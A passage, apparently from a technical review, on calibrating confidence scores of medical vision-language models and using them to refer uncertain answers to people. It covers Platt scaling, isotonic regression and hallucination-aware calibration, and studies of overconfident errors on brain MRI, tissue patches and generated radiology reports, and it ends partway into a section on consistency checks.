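Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the labelled cases by score, marks each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and averages neighbors wherever the values fall. Four cases marked 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The result is a step function, and a new case gets the value of the step its score lands on.

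### Why the order of cases stays the same

Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function of the score, such as Platt scaling with a positive $a$. For any two cases $i$ and $j$ and any threshold $\tau$,

$$c_i > c_j \iff g(c_i) > g(c_j)$$

$$c_i \ge \tau \iff g(c_i) \ge g(\tau)$$

Recalibrating confidence scores with a strictly increasing function $g$ preserves their ranking. AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, so it does not change. The risk-coverage curve does not change either, because a threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the new scores accepts exactly the cases that $\tau$ accepted on the old ones.

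Here are five invented answers to yes-or-no questions. Answer A is a confident miss, such as "no pneumothorax" on a film that shows one. The temperature is 4, the Platt function has $a = 5$ and $d = -3.8$, and the isotonic step function is fitted to a different set of labelled cases.

| Answer | Raw score | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Error rate if the rule accepts down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
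| A (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 100% |
| B (right) | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 50% |
| C (right) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 33% |
| D (right) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 25% |
| E (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 40% |

The raw scores average 0.85, although only three of the five answers are right. The Platt scores average 0.60, which matches the accuracy. But A still has the highest score, so any cutoff that accepts at least one answer accepts A.

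If a team keeps its threshold at 0.9, it accepts A, B and C with the raw scores and nothing with the Platt scores. Raising the threshold above 0.99 on the raw scores would have had the same effect. If the team then lowers the threshold on the Platt scores until it accepts an answer, it accepts A first.

The argument assumes a strictly increasing function, and the real methods depart from that slightly. Isotonic regression creates ties. In the table, it gives A and B the same score, which raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.58 because ties count half, but no threshold can accept B without A. Temperature scaling can change the order of cases when a question has three or more options. An answer with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 outranks one with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, but at $T = 2$ their top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51. These swaps hardly affect very confident answers. With three options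 and $T = 2$, an answer that starts at 0.99 ends between 0.88 and 0.91, above any answer that started at 0.97 or lower.

Platt scaling could even reverse the confidence order, if errors in the labelled set scored higher than right answers and the slope $a$ came out negative. The rule would then accept the least confident answers first and do badly on ordinary images, where the original order is mostly right.

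*Instinct vs. Reflection* deliberately preserves the ranking of cases in its last step, which adds one constant to the log-odds of every score so that the average score equals the accuracy. An earlier step can change the ranking because it combines five signals: the probability of the chosen option, the stated confidence, the agreement between those two, the gap between the two most likely options, and how concentrated the probabilities are. But none of these signals has a negative weight, so a wrong answer that matches or beats a right one on all five never ranks below it, and a strong prior can raise all five together.

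### Eight models on medical questions

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested how much recalibration helps in practice. They used eight open-weight models from three families, with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, and 2,012 questions (670 yes-or-no and 1,342 open) from three medical image benchmarks (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). A small language model judged the open answers against the reference, so some of those labels are probably wrong. The main confidence score was agreement among 20 sampled answers.

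| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 86% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 94% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 95% | 0.30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55% | 77% | 0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 81% | 0.19 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 77% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 64% | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 75% | 0.28 |

All eight models were overconfident, and the gap was wider on open questions than on yes-or-no ones. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family, separately for each type of question and for all questions together, and calibration improved in 8 of the 15 comparisons and got worse in 7. Among the Qwen3-VL models, accuracy and average confidence both rose by nine points from the smallest to the largest.

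Recalibration functions, fitted on part of the data and tested on the rest five times over, greatly reduced calibration error. For stated confidence on open questions, averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.419 to 0.042, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.035. On yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling cut it from 0.243 to 0.038.

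Platt scaling did not change the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions, which was 0.710 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.614 for InternVL3-8B and 0.603 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Isotonic regression changed these figures by at most 0.006.

For each of the 355 yes-or-no questions from SLAKE, all 20 samples from Qwen3-VL-32B agreed, so every answer scored 1.00, although about 70 were wrong. Platt scaling maps such a constant score to roughly the model's accuracy, about 0.80, which reduced the calibration error from 0.197 to zero. But every answer still had the same score, so the AUROC stayed at 0.5 and the score could not help decide which answers to refer.

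*Hallucination-Aware Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Byun, Park and colleagues, shows one such error. Given a brain MRI from SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-8B answered that there were no abnormal findings, with a stated confidence of 95%, but the scan showed edema and an enhancing tumor. Recalibration would lower that score, but it would lower every other 95% score from the same model by the same amount.

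### Asking for confidence in a different way

The proof does not cover changing the prompt, because the model then produces new answers with new scores, which could come out in a better order. Byun and colleagues tried eight ways of getting a score. Two sampled answers, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The other six asked the model to state its confidence, for example with a warning that it would be punished for confident errors, or with a request for three guesses and a probability for each.

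None of these prompts helped consistently. Asking for three guesses cut the calibration error of InternVL3-8B on open questions from 0.353 to 0.140, but raised that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.363 to 0.420. The warning about punishment slightly worsened calibration for both models. Step-by-step reasoning before each sampled answer improved the ranking for Qwen3-VL-32B, raising AUROC on open questions from 0.641 to 0.771, but lowered AUROC for LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 0.706 to 0.628. A team may well find a prompt that suits its model, but it needs labelled cases to know which one, and step-by-step reasoning makes the model generate 20 to 50 times as much text.

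Another of the eight methods asked for an answer first, then for confidence in a separate query. On open questions, it raised the calibration error of all three mid-sized models above 0.7. The answers may explain this more than the confidence scores do. LLaVA-NeXT-34B got no open questions right with this method, which suggests that the first query, unlike most of the others, produced replies in a form that the judge rejected.

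Xuan and colleagues got better results with a two-stage prompt designed for images, which brought confidence closer to accuracy. They also found that models that reason with images were consistently better calibrated than others. Both results concern calibration, so they don't show whether fewer errors would pass a confidence threshold. No prompt in these studies reliably fixes the ranking of answers by confidence. Training a model to state its confidence may do so, but that changes the model itself.

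### Adding a signal about the image

To change the order of cases, a method needs information that the confidence score does not contain. Byun and colleagues propose hallucination-aware calibration (HAC), which adds a second number, $h$, meant to rise when an answer doesn't rest on the image. They take $h$ from VASE, short for vision-amplified semantic entropy, which samples ten answers for the original image and ten for a slightly altered copy, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out they are after contrasting the two sets. The simplest version of HAC is Platt scaling with two inputs:

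$$s = \sigma(a c + b h + d)$$

A variant that multiplies the confidence by a factor shrinking with $h$ performs about as well. In all 160 fits, $a$ was at least zero and $b$ at most zero, so higher confidence never lowered the final score and higher $h$ never raised it.

For Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions, with agreement as the confidence score, the average fitted values were $a = 3.34$, $b = -0.94$ and $d = -2.37$. An answer with perfect agreement scores 0.73 if $h = 0$ but only 0.29 if $h = 2$, well below the 0.57 for an answer with 80% agreement and $h = 0$. Recalibrating the agreement score alone could not rank the 80% answer above the one with perfect agreement.

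HAC raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models, and by 7.3 points on open questions. For stated confidence on open questions, which initially ranked answers poorly, AUROC rose by 10.1 points. Calibration error was about as low as with Platt scaling. The averages below come from the published figures for each model.

| Questions | Confidence score | AUROC before | AUROC with HAC |
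|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Agreement | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Open | Stated | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Yes or no | Agreement | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Yes or no | Stated | 0.58 | 0.61 |

These values are modest. At 0.73, a wrong answer still outranks a right one in more than a quarter of pairs, and on yes-or-no questions in more than a third. The best result for any model on open questions was 0.80. The signal is weakest on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there fluid around the lung?", where a model is most likely to default to a "normal" answer. Its correlation with correctness was about −0.47 on open questions and between −0.16 and −0.20 on yes-or-no ones.

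Byun and colleagues did not report prior-driven errors separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from them. The gain on these errors is probably smaller. If the prior is strong enough that all 20 samples give the same answer, they form a single group and the entropy is zero, the value that VASE gives to a well-grounded answer. But an altered image can still help detect errors when samples from the original are unanimous. On the SLAKE questions where every answer from Qwen3-VL-32B had scored 1.00, HAC raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.65.

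The web page also ranks eight answers that InternVL3-8B gave to open questions from VQA-RAD. The most confident answer, scored 1.00, was wrong. Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.78 but left it in first place. HAC correctly moved three other errors down the ranking, but it gave this one 0.79 and still ranked it first, because its $h$ was only 0.7. It also moved a correct answer with an $h$ of 2.6 down to second from last. HAC raised AUROC over the eight answers from 0.44 to 0.56, but a rule that accepted only the top answer would have accepted an error under all three scores.

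HAC also needs 20 extra generations per question, though they can run in parallel. Byun and colleagues evaluated general-purpose models on benchmarks and list testing in real clinical settings as future work.

### Asking the model to abstain

A prompt can let the model decline to answer instead of asking for a confidence score. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) added a line telling the model to return "unknown" if it found an image ambiguous and could not classify it confidently. They tested GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. All six are at least 18 months old.

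This worked well on everyday photographs. The models sorted photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and automobiles, as the researchers added more and more noise. Accuracy fell as the noise grew when the extra line was absent, but with it the models declined more of the noisier pictures and were right much more often on the rest. In another test, 1,200 of 3,000 photographs belonged to none of the ten categories. GPT-4o-mini declined 97% of those and rarely declined a photograph that did belong.

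It worked less well on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The set had 500 normal ECGs, 500 abnormal ones and 500 drawings of random lines, and the models had to answer "normal", "abnormal" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini declined all 500 drawings, but only 36% of the images it declined were drawings, so it must also have declined about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. If declined cases go to a person, that person would have to review almost everything. Llama 3.2 11B made the opposite mistake and classified about 350 of the 500 drawings as heart tracings. Qwen 2 7B got nearly everything right, so the outcome depended heavily on the model.

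Wang and Nalisnick found that galaxies were harder still for the models. They used 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort galaxies by shape and their level of agreement is recorded. Accuracy fell as the volunteers disagreed more, and letting the models decline to answer barely helped. The researchers think the models lacked the knowledge to see that the images were ambiguous. They suggest checking for this without labelled data by asking a model for 20 captions of the same image and measuring how much they differ. The captions varied more for noisy photographs, but no more for ambiguous galaxies than for clear ones. If captions don't vary more on the hard images in some field, letting the model decline is unlikely to help much there.

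All of these tests used images that were damaged, ambiguous or out of place. A prior-driven error can happen on a sharp, valid film with a plain abnormality, where the image gives the model no reason to decline. Wang and Nalisnick did not test images that contradict an expectation, so their results on photographs are weak evidence about this case. The prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* that asks whether the image fits the question is similarly limited, because a chest film with a missed pneumothorax does fit a question about pneumothorax.

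### What a recalibrated score is good for

Byun and colleagues recommend Platt scaling or a similar method as a minimum for medical VLMs. This is reasonable, since the fitting takes almost no computation and the uncalibrated scores are badly misleading. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94.3% on the three benchmarks, which would correspond to 57 errors in 1,000 answers. At its actual accuracy, it would make 395.

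Recalibration helps in choosing a threshold, because Chow's rule works only if the score is close to the probability that the answer is right. It can also show that a score is not good enough for its intended use. After Platt scaling, the highest score among the eight InternVL3-8B answers was 0.78, so a hospital that wanted 90% confidence would send all eight to a reviewer. Using the raw scores, it would have accepted six, three of which were wrong.

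A recalibrated score also lets a team plan its workload before anyone checks the new cases. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 unlabelled films, and 300 of them are above the threshold, with an average score of 0.94. It can expect to review 700 films and miss about 18 errors among the other 300.

This estimate holds only while the new films resemble the ones the team used for fitting. If overall accuracy changes, the constant shift from *Instinct vs. Reflection* can correct the average score using only the new accuracy. It cannot correct for a change in how common a disease is, because it moves the scores of "yes" and "no" answers in the same direction. When a disease becomes more common, a "yes" is more likely to be right and a "no" less likely.

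## When confidence follows the answer given: normal findings and missed disease

Suppose a VLM reads brain scans and states 95% confidence with every "yes, there is a tumor" and 85% with every "no". A referral rule with a 90% threshold accepts each "yes" and sends each "no" to a person. The confidence score adds no information beyond the answer, so the rule's reliability depends on how often a "yes" is correct in the population being scanned. If the model instead states the higher confidence with "no", every normal reading is accepted without review, including any tumors the model missed. Some of those readings will be default answers, given because most scans show nothing.

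### Separating the answer from the case

In their brain MRI study, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues worked out how much of a score's link with correctness comes from the answer alone. They start from the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence, and split it by the answer given:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,z) = \underbrace{q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mathrm{PPV}-\mathrm{NPV})}_{\text{answer term}} + \underbrace{q\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid \text{no})}_{\text{within-answer terms}}$$

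- $c$ is the confidence, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
- $q$ is the share of cases that the model answers "yes"
- $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are its average confidence on "yes" and on "no" answers
- PPV and NPV (positive and negative predictive value) are the shares of "yes" and of "no" answers that are right
- $\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid \text{yes})$ is the covariance among the "yes" answers only, and likewise for "no"

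The answer term is large when the model is much more confident in one answer than the other and one of them is right much more often. The within-answer terms are positive when, among cases given the same answer, correct answers have higher confidence than incorrect ones. The split is exact for any score if every quantity in it is computed from the same cases.

Suppose a model reads 100 invented slices from patients, with the scores from the opening paragraph. It answers "yes" on 50, of which 40 are right, and "no" on 50, of which 20 are right. The answer term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.85) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.01. The within-answer terms are zero because every "yes" has the same score and so does every "no". Although the correlation of 0.41 between confidence and correctness looks encouraging, the rule can only accept the 50 "yes" answers, with 20% errors, or all 100 answers, with 40% errors.

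If the same model sees 100 healthy people and again answers "yes" for half of them, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right. The answer term becomes 0.25 × 0.10 × (0 − 1) = −0.025, and the correlation is −1.

If the score in the patient example varies a little within "yes", at 0.96 for the 40 right answers and 0.91 for the 10 wrong ones, the average is still 0.95. This variation adds only 0.004 to the covariance, but a threshold of 0.96 now accepts 40 answers, all correct.

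| Invented case | Answer term | Within-answer terms | The highest threshold that accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, one score per answer | 0.010 | 0 | 50 answers, 10 wrong |
| Healthy people, one score per answer | −0.025 | 0 | 50 answers, all wrong |
| Patients, right "yes" answers score higher | 0.010 | 0.004 | 40 answers, none wrong |

### Eight models on patients and healthy volunteers

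The researchers asked eight models whether each of 3,888 slices showed a tumor or gross abnormality. Of these slices, 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers and 1,206 from glioma patients. Experts outlined a lesion or a treatment-related change on 840 of the patients' slices. No threshold kept errors to 5% for any of the models on the 1,206 patient slices.

| Model | "Yes" on patients' lesion slices | "No" on patients' clear slices | "No" on volunteers' slices | Answer with higher stated confidence |
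|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 62% | 96% | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 87% | 71% | Yes (inferred) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 98% | 84% | Yes (inferred) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 47% | 27% | No (inferred) |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 81% | 73% | No (inferred) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 53% | Yes |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 63% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 69% | Yes |

No model is good at detecting lesions, and most differ mainly in how readily they answer "yes". Their stated confidence barely reflects their errors. MedGemma-4B's confidence averages 0.95 in every group of slices, although the model misses more than half of the lesions.

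Gemma-4-12B shows most clearly that confidence follows the answer given. Its average confidence was 0.969 on right "yes" answers and 0.970 on wrong ones, and 0.905 on "no" answers whether they were right or wrong. These averages give an answer term of roughly +0.006 on patients, where 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, and roughly −0.016 on the volunteers. Both values are rough because the averages pool the two groups. Gemma's measured correlation on the volunteers was −0.82. For all eight models, the correlation had opposite signs on volunteers and patients, though for some models it was close to zero.

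Gemma-4-12B's confidence is still somewhat useful. Accepting all its "yes" answers on patients would give 17% errors, so for it to keep 24.4% of slices at a 10% error limit, its confidence must partly separate right "yes" answers from wrong ones. A small group of high-scoring answers can be mostly right even when the two averages are equal.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues then compared the best threshold with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or everything. At a limit of 20% errors, the rule without confidence accepted 51.9% of patients' slices for Gemma-4-12B, against 48.3% for the best threshold. For MedGemma-4B, the rule accepted 35.2%, while no threshold could accept any slices within the limit. About 84% of MedGemma-4B's "yes" answers were right, against only 38% of its "no" answers, but it appears to state higher confidence with "no", so a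 threshold accepts the less accurate "no" answers first. The threshold did better for Qwen3.6-27B. The model's "yes" answers were wrong 20.2% of the time, just over the limit, and a threshold that rejected a few of them accepted 57.8% of the slices.

Accepting all of a model's "yes" answers or all of its "no" answers would have exceeded the 5% error limit on these patients, because every model was wrong on at least 14% of its "yes" answers and at least 54% of its "no" answers. A model could have met the limit only if its confidence separated right from wrong among cases given the same answer, and no model's confidence did this well enough.

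### Why a test on healthy people rewards missed tumors

The correct answer for a healthy volunteer is always "no", so the error rate is the share of "yes" answers, and a model that always answered "no" would make no errors. InternVL2.5-8B answered "yes" on 4% of the volunteers' slices, so it would pass a 5% error limit without referring any slices. On the patients, it answered "no" on 710 slices, and 485 of those showed a lesion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would pass a 20% limit on the volunteers, but it missed 96% of the lesions.

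A sample of only healthy cases can't test the confidence score either. Every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so neither answer includes both correct and incorrect cases for the score to separate. Both within-answer terms are therefore zero regardless of the scores, and the correlation only reflects which answer the model states more confidently.

Mixed samples have a milder version of this problem. The volunteers' scans differ from the patients' in more than disease. They come from other scanners and still show the skull and scalp, which the patients' images do not. Reweighting only the patients' slices, with each model's hit rates unchanged, isolates the effect of the share of disease. At the original mix of 70% lesion slices, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong, but at 10% lesion slices, 81% would be. Its "no" answers would then be wrong only about 6% of the time, but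 they have lower confidence, so a threshold would refer them and accept the "yes" answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the change in prior odds between a hospital ward and an emergency department, but applied to a whole class of answers.

Average confidence hardly changed with lesion size. On the smallest lesions (0.25 to 1 cm²), the models answered "yes" on 3% to 46% of slices. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice as many of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence only went from 0.95 to 0.96. A doctor looking at the confidence score would get almost no warning on the slices where a miss is most likely.

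In the recheck on large lesions and clear negatives, the four models tested had a specificity (the share of clear slices answered "no") of 57% to 81%. They would have needed 91% to 94% for all their "yes" answers together to meet a 5% limit.

### Whether the missed lesions are default-normal answers

These misses look like cases where the models answered "normal" by default, but the study cannot show this, because a model that detects lesions poorly would produce the same table. Nobody asked the models the question without an image, so there is no measure of their default answer.

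The answers are also hard to explain with one simple prior. Gemma-3-4B answered "yes" on 73% of the volunteers' slices, and Gemma-4-12B on nearly half, so both models report disease too often. Their errors resemble the findings, skewed toward disease, that models invented when Asadi and colleagues sent no image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best candidate for a model that defaults to "normal", answered "yes" on 4% of lesion slices, 2% of the patients' clear slices and 16% of the volunteers' slices. If it ignored the image, those three rates would be about equal, so something in the image other than the tumor affected its answers. The visible skull is a possible cause, though the researchers didn't test it.

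MedGemma-4B is Gemma-3-4B with further medical training. It correctly answered "no" on 73% of the volunteers' slices, compared with 27% for Gemma-3-4B, and found 42% of lesions, compared with 62%. The model could have shifted toward "no" because it learned from medical data that most scans are normal. But the training also changed the part of the model that processes images, and the average of its accuracy on lesion slices and on clear slices, both from patients, rose from 0.55 to 0.62, so at least some of the change comes from reading the images better.

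### Confident errors on five kinds of question

In an earlier audit, *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) tested six of the eight models on almost the same slices, so their results are not independent of the ones above. They asked five multiple-choice questions about each slice: the type of MRI sequence, the plane of the slice, whether it shows a brain, whether a tumor is visible and which side a lesion is on. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 0.8 or more. Average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

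The same figures show how many of the errors a threshold of 0.8 would let through.

| Model | Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong with confidence of 0.8 or more | Share of errors above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 33% | 33% | Nearly all |
| MedGemma-4B | 43% | 43% | Nearly all |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47% | 46% | 99% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43% | 43% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44% | 36% | 82% |
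| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49% | 36% | 73% |

For four of the six models, a reviewer who saw only the answers with confidence below 0.8 would see almost none of the mistakes. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, had the highest average confidence on its errors, 0.968.

The 33% to 46% figure pools all five questions, so it is not a rate of missed disease. Every model was close to guessing on the side of the lesion, and many of the confident errors therefore have nothing to do with a normal reading. In a separate test with open questions, the models also reported unsupported findings on 3% to 13% of the inputs where there was nothing to find. The audit supports a broad claim that these models are confident when wrong, but it provides little evidence on whether they miss disease more often than they report disease that isn't there.

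### One confidence value for 96% of tissue samples

When a model has nine possible answers instead of two, its default answer can be something other than "normal". *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* tested MedGemma-27b-it and the general model it derives from, Gemma-3-27b-it, on sorting small patches of stained bowel tissue into nine types, such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle, normal lining and tumor. The study used 10,004 patches for validation and 7,180 from a separate group of patients.

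MedGemma gave 96% of patches the same stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.499 on the validation patches and 0.528 on the separate group. The researchers ranked the patches by confidence, simulated referring the least confident ones to a specialist, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining patches across all referral rates from 0% to 99%. They compared this with a ranking based only on the predicted type, which first refers patches whose predicted label was least often right on the validation patches.

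| Model and patches | Random order | Stated confidence | Predicted type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, validation | 0.406 | 0.402 | 0.554 |
| MedGemma, separate patients | 0.352 | 0.389 | 0.577 |
| Gemma-3, validation | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.416 |
| Gemma-3, separate patients | 0.309 | 0.425 | 0.392 |

MedGemma's predicted label alone separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its confidence score did, which supports setting review rules separately for each predicted class. The validation rows overstate how well the label ranking works because its accuracy figures came from the same patches, but the row for separate patches avoids this problem. Gemma-3's confidence did better than its labels. It took nine different values and, among patches with the same predicted type, still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 for smooth muscle and 0.96 for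 lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell). In terms of the covariance formula, Gemma-3 has a real within-answer signal and MedGemma has almost none.

The probability MedGemma gave its label varies, but it fails in another way. On a sample of 2,000 patches from the separate group, it ranked answers well within a type, with an AUROC of 0.90 among patches labelled background and 0.88 among those labelled fat. But MedGemma labelled 57.5% of the patches smooth muscle, with an average probability of 0.94, and only 13% of those labels were right. Background and fat labels had average probabilities of 0.81 and 0.84 and were right 88% of the time. When the types are pooled, most of the errors rank near the top, and the ranking is worse than random. The patches in this group come from only 25 slides, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the reversal is reported as tentative.

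MedGemma defaults to smooth muscle here, giving that label to 90% of normal lining patches and 84% of mucus patches, with the same stated confidence of 0.95. In a pilot on 450 patches, smooth muscle made up between 1% and 51% of its answers, depending on how the prompt was worded. With one restructured prompt, MedGemma's stated confidence ranked its answers to some degree (AUROC 0.61 and 0.65), but only about 27% of those answers were correct.

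As a check on another experiment, the researchers also sent MedGemma five versions of the prompt without an image. Four of them produced "normal colon lining" every time and one produced "tumor". This check is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a prior. MedGemma usually answered "normal" without an image, but usually answered "smooth muscle" when shown normal tissue. This complicates a simple explanation based on priors, because the answer a model overuses on real images may not be the one it gives without an image.

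### Reports that fall back on common phrases

Radiology reports mostly list abnormalities that are absent, so it is easy to write a plausible one without finding anything. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that write reports from chest CT scans. A separate program checked each report for 18 possible findings and compared the results with the radiologist's findings.

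The models mentioned 19% to 30% of the findings in the most common quarter of the list and 0% to 9% of those in the rarest quarter. The effective number of two-word phrases in their reports was also lower, between 271 and 1,393, compared with 2,402 for the radiologists. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues call this template collapse. They blame small datasets in which most findings are absent from any given scan, so a model trained to predict the next word gains more from learning the usual normal sentences than from learning to describe a rare lesion. Ahmed and colleagues' result on how little a rare finding can reduce the training loss is consistent with this explanation.

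The researchers also built a system in which a detection network, trained with extra weight on rare findings, gives a probability for each of the 18 findings. A language model then writes the report from that list and from similar past reports. The system reported 63% of the rarest findings and 62% of the most common ones. That suggests the scans contain evidence the other models did not use, although the system's different image encoder may also explain some of the difference. On average, 41% of the findings it reported were correct, compared with 49% for CT-CHAT, the best of the four other models on this measure.

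This is the most direct evidence in this section of something like default-normal reporting, but one of its measures, similarity to a set of normal reports, is hard to interpret. The four models' reports scored 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the new system. There is no score for the radiologists' own reports, which also consist largely of normal statements, so it is unclear how high accurate reports would score.

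### A report written without the image

If models lean on a template, they may or may not do better than the template itself. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fixed report that contains only normal findings and is the same for every patient. Its wording comes from normal reports in each dataset's training set. In MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray collection, that wording appears verbatim in 1,136 of the 62,101 normal training reports.

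To score a report, a language model splits it and the radiologist's report into single findings, matches them, and grades how serious each difference is. The score is the number of serious errors per report, including missed and unsupported findings. Radiologists who audited 60 cases confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the counted errors, but they agreed with the grade for only 75 of 100 errors graded as serious, so the counts are somewhat high.

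The table compares the template with the model that made the fewest serious errors on each dataset.

| Dataset | Template: missed + unsupported | Best model | Model: missed + unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.48 + 0.05 = 2.53 | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 + 0.63 = 2.08 |
| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 2.95 + 0.03 = 2.98 | MAIRA-2 | 2.00 + 0.19 = 2.19 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.37 + 0.01 = 0.38 | MAIRA-2 | 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37 |
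| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 1.85 + 0.26 = 2.11 | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 + 0.38 = 1.67 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 + 0 = 2.39 | CT-CHAT | 2.26 + 0.37 = 2.63 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 + 0 = 5.34 | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 + 1.31 = 5.38 |
| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | 2.41 + 0 = 2.41 | NV-Reason-CT | 2.24 + 0.55 = 2.79 |

Of the ten chest X-ray models, only CheXagent-2 3B, CheXOne and MAIRA-2 beat the template on MIMIC-CXR. The same three beat it on CheXpert Plus, which has just 62 cases. On IU-Xray, where most films are normal, the template made so few errors that no model was reliably better.

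The 13 CT models tested did much worse. The template beat them in 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset. NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT beat the template on CT-RATE, and nnFoundationViT tied with it on Merlin-CT.

A model that copied the normal template would tie with it, so losing to the template doesn't mean that a model defaults to normal. Models usually lose by adding unsupported findings, as the Merlin-CT row shows. There, nnFoundationViT catches 1.27 serious findings per report that the template misses, but adds 1.31 that the radiologist's report does not support. The other CT models catch fewer of the missed findings, and most add many unsupported serious claims, up to 3.2 per report, nearly all of which assert something abnormal.

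Some of these claims are prior-driven errors. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the CT-RATE scans where the radiologist did and in 49% of those where the radiologist did not, so the claim should raise the odds of atelectasis by a factor of only about 1.2. For NV-Reason-CT the shares were 47% and 11%, a factor of more than four. The Merlin model reported a removed uterus in 84% of Merlin-CT cases, and in 86% of the cases where the radiologist described a prostate. Corbière and colleagues attribute such claims to priors because the claims barely depend on the scan, but they did not check this by running the models without images.

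Their figures for CT-CHAT do not fit easily with template collapse. They found that it reports atelectasis, emphysema and nodules in 57% to 65% of the scans that have them, while Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that it mentions only 21% of even the most common findings. Whether CT-CHAT reports too few findings or too many seems to depend on the test. Both teams used CT-RATE, so differences in how they prompted the model or read its reports may explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause.

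The ranking also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If both count equally, two of the 41 CT combinations beat the template. Seven beat it if a false alarm counts half as much as a miss, and 13 do if it counts a quarter as much. A lower weight on false alarms may be reasonable for a draft that a radiologist will check against the scan, since the radiologist can delete a false finding but may not notice a missing one.

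Some "unsupported" claims could also be true, because the scoring treats a finding that the radiologist left out as absent. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) shows that a generated chest X-ray report can score higher against one reference than against another that conveys identical findings in a different style. These effects are probably too small to explain the weakest results. For the best model to tie with the template, 43% of its unsupported claims on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM would have to stop counting as errors.

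Simpler scores would have hidden this. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with the radiologist's report, ranked the template first on both chest CT datasets, ahead of every model that used the scan. Choosing or training a model by that score would reward sentences that describe normal findings. The reports in both studies lack confidence scores, so there is no evidence yet on whether a referral rule would catch reports that miss a lesion.

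## Consistency checks: repeated answers, rephrased questions and second models

A consistency check changes something that should not affect the answer and sends the case to a person if the answer changes anyway. The check can ask the question again with a new random sample, reword it, add faint noise to the image, or ask another model. None of these methods requires knowing the correct answer, and most work on a VLM that returns only text.

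A consistency check catches a prior-driven error only when it changes whatever produced the error. Asking the same model again changes neither its prior nor how it uses the image. Rewording the question can shift the prior a little, and a second model may or may not share that prior.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy adapts the agreement score to free text by counting meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

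1. Sample several answers to the same question. They use ten.
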